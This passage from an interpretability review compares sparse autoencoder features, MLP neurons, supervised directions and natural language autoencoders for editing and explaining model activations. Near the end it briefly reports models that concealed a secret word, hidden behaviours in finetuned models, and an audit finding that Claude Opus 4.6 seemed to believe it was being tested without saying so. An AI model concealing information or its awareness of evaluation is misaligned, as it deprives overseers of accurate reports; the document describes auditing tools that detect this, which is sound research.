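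They also chose a separate clamping value for each feature, from 100 to 575, whereas by their account AxBench used one value for all features. Their SAEs were sparser too, although a separate comparison suggested that this made little difference. On Gemma-2-9B, features from several forums scored about as well as AxBench had reported for LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small set of added weights, but prompting still did better. A random sample of features with their Neuronpedia labels did about as badly as AxBench had reported, so the new features and labels seem to account for much of the improvement.

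This counters the claim that SAE features can't steer, but it doesn't show that one can find a feature for any given concept. The procedure keeps only the best matches out of about 131,000 features and uses whatever concepts they represent. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, which suggests that the new concepts were simpler. LoRA might also have scored higher on them, but its figure comes from AxBench's original concepts.

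The most useful result for counterfactual explanations is that performance fell only slightly when Jørgensen and Hansen stopped filtering features by their effect on the output. Features chosen only for when they were active therefore usually had the effect that their labels suggest. At least for the few features that match a tag closely, this is more encouraging than Arad and colleagues' finding that the same feature seldom scores well both on when it is active and on its effect on the output.

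Automatic descriptions can be too coarse to identify which feature affects a model's answer. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. In one group, all the features looked related to the colour blue, and the prompt asked for the colour of a sapphire.

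The scores are open to doubt. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the judge had given a concept rating of zero to several answers that were about the labelled topic. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers higher than the judge did, but didn't clearly favour one steering method. AxBench also measures no side effects beyond fluency and instruction-following. A "France" feature that also added wine and Catholicism to the answers could get the top score, so a good score is little evidence of separability.

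Benchmarks that score SAEs by their reconstruction or descriptions have a different weakness. According to Bal, SAEBench found across more than 200 SAEs that better scores on such measures didn't reliably lead to better practical performance. Similarly, Shi and colleagues found that barely trained SAEs can score almost as well as fully trained ones.

### Returning to neurons

The "neurons" in these comparisons are the individual numbers in an activation. Several studies from 2026 instead concern MLP neurons, the units inside an MLP. Each MLP neuron has a value a_i and one fixed output vector w_i, and the MLP adds a sum of these vectors to the residual stream. Changing a neuron therefore changes the activation by an exact amount:

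h′ = h + (a′_i − a_i) w_i

This has the same form as clamping an SAE feature, but it needs no dictionary and leaves no reconstruction error. However, it covers only what one MLP adds, while an SAE on the residual stream also captures what attention and earlier layers contribute.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. This is surprising because Marks and colleagues had needed far more neurons than features for their circuits.

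The traditional objection to neurons is that they respond to unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to both religious and hacking contexts, but it adds "John" in each, for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This matters for a counterfactual about a single input, because a neuron with several roles may have only one of them on that input.

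Neuron-based explanations may be long, though. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, even if most of them represent related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods. Neurons also detect harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

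In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron values to zero on each run raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it, though this test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. A stronger result is that the descriptions could be used to write new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Such passages could help in finding a real input that has the same effect as an edit, which is a problem for both neuron edits and SAE edits.

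Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata treats a neuron's strong positive and strong negative values as separate poles, and estimates that about 90% of these poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. An earlier OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis based on preliminary audits, and the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job.

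If this is right, there is much less reason to train a dictionary. But interpretable neurons may not be separable, and none of these results comes from a test like RAVEL, in which an edit has to change one attribute and preserve the others. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) factorises MLP activations directly into features that are combinations of neurons. Its motivation is that SAEs often struggle in causal tests and that their training has no explicit link to the model's computations.

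### Editing a description

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary English instead of as a list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds one from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short text, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. The two are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate.

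To make an edit, one verbalises the activation as a text t, changes the text to t′, and adds the difference between the two reconstructions R:

h′ = h + α [R(t′) − R(t)]

Like an error-preserving edit, this method leaves in place whatever the text does not capture. *VERS* (2026) uses it to steer Qwen3-1.7B. It verbalises activations from one piece of the model's reasoning, edits the texts, and combines the results into one fixed direction. It then adds that direction at paragraph breaks while the model writes, without running the NLA again.

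For "The key to the cabinets", one could change "a singular subject" to "a plural subject" in the description. This edit is easier to understand than a change to feature 4,217, and it doesn't require a dictionary with a matching feature. But the difference between the two reconstructions may reflect more than grammatical number. A useful control would be to reword the description without changing its meaning and measure how much the reconstruction changes.

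The descriptions may also be wrong, because the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction but not truthful text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that both halves were first trained on Claude-written summaries of the preceding text, because training was unstable without it. A description can therefore include plausible details about the text that are absent from the activation.

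Researchers can check this by making a change whose meaning they know. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test that adds vectors for 58 concepts to a model's activations and uses a judge to check whether the descriptions mention those concepts. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took models that had learned to conceal a secret word, verbalised the difference between each model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the word in most cases.

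### Labels, discovery and edits compared

| Search space | Labels needed | What it can discover | How to make an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised directions and subspaces | Examples with and without the concept, or the answer each edit should give | Only concepts chosen in advance | Add a difference of averages, or copy the donor's position in the subspace |
| SAE features | None for training, but each feature needs a label afterwards | Concepts that have a direction in the dictionary | Change the feature value |
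| MLP neurons | None, and no training, but each neuron needs a description | Concepts that single neurons or small groups represent | Change the neuron's value |
| NLAs | No concept labels, but summaries of text to start training | Anything the verbaliser can put into words | Change the text and add the difference between reconstructions |

A supervised direction is usually a better choice than SAE features for a question such as whether the subject's number determines the verb. The concept is known, sentence pairs are easy to write, and the direction doesn't depend on whether an SAE learned the concept as a single feature. Editing along a supervised direction requires the same checks as a feature edit, including tests with control donors and on new sentences.

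Supervised methods can find only concepts that someone has already thought of. Someone who fitted directions for the colour, shape and lettering of railway cars would not learn from them that a classifier also responds to a view down a receding track. Bender and colleagues found that cue by searching an SAE, whereas their supervised dictionaries contained only attributes they already knew.

Poor separability is also less harmful when the aim is to find hypotheses. A feature that changes both country and continent is a bad basis for claiming that only the country matters, but it still gives the analyst a reason to investigate geography. If the lead is wrong, the analyst wastes only one experiment, as long as they run it before presenting the feature as an explanation.

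The practical difficulty is the number of candidate features. According to a post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them related to syntax or to particular words. The post describes an attempt to address this by averaging activations over a whole turn of the conversation before applying an SAE. Ranking features by whether editing them flips the decision is another way to shorten the list.

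Other tools besides SAEs now exist for this purpose. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to find cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models. But in the CHIVE experiments, neither SAE features nor NLA descriptions helped predict which changes to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour.

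An SAE still has an advantage over an NLA for systematic searches. It assigns a value to the same features on every input, so a program can count how often a feature is active, compare it across classes, and repeat the same edit on thousands of examples. An NLA produces a new description each time, and someone has to decide whether two descriptions mean the same thing. MLP neurons share the SAE's advantage and need no additional training, but choosing between neurons and SAE features would require comparing how many verified causes each basis reveals on the same task.

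Once an SAE feature suggests a cause, labels become much easier to get. In the railway example, one can collect photographs with and without a receding track, fit a supervised direction to half of them, and test that direction and the original feature on the other half. If the supervised direction flips decisions and the feature doesn't, the SAE helped identify a real cause, but its feature is a poor way to edit it.
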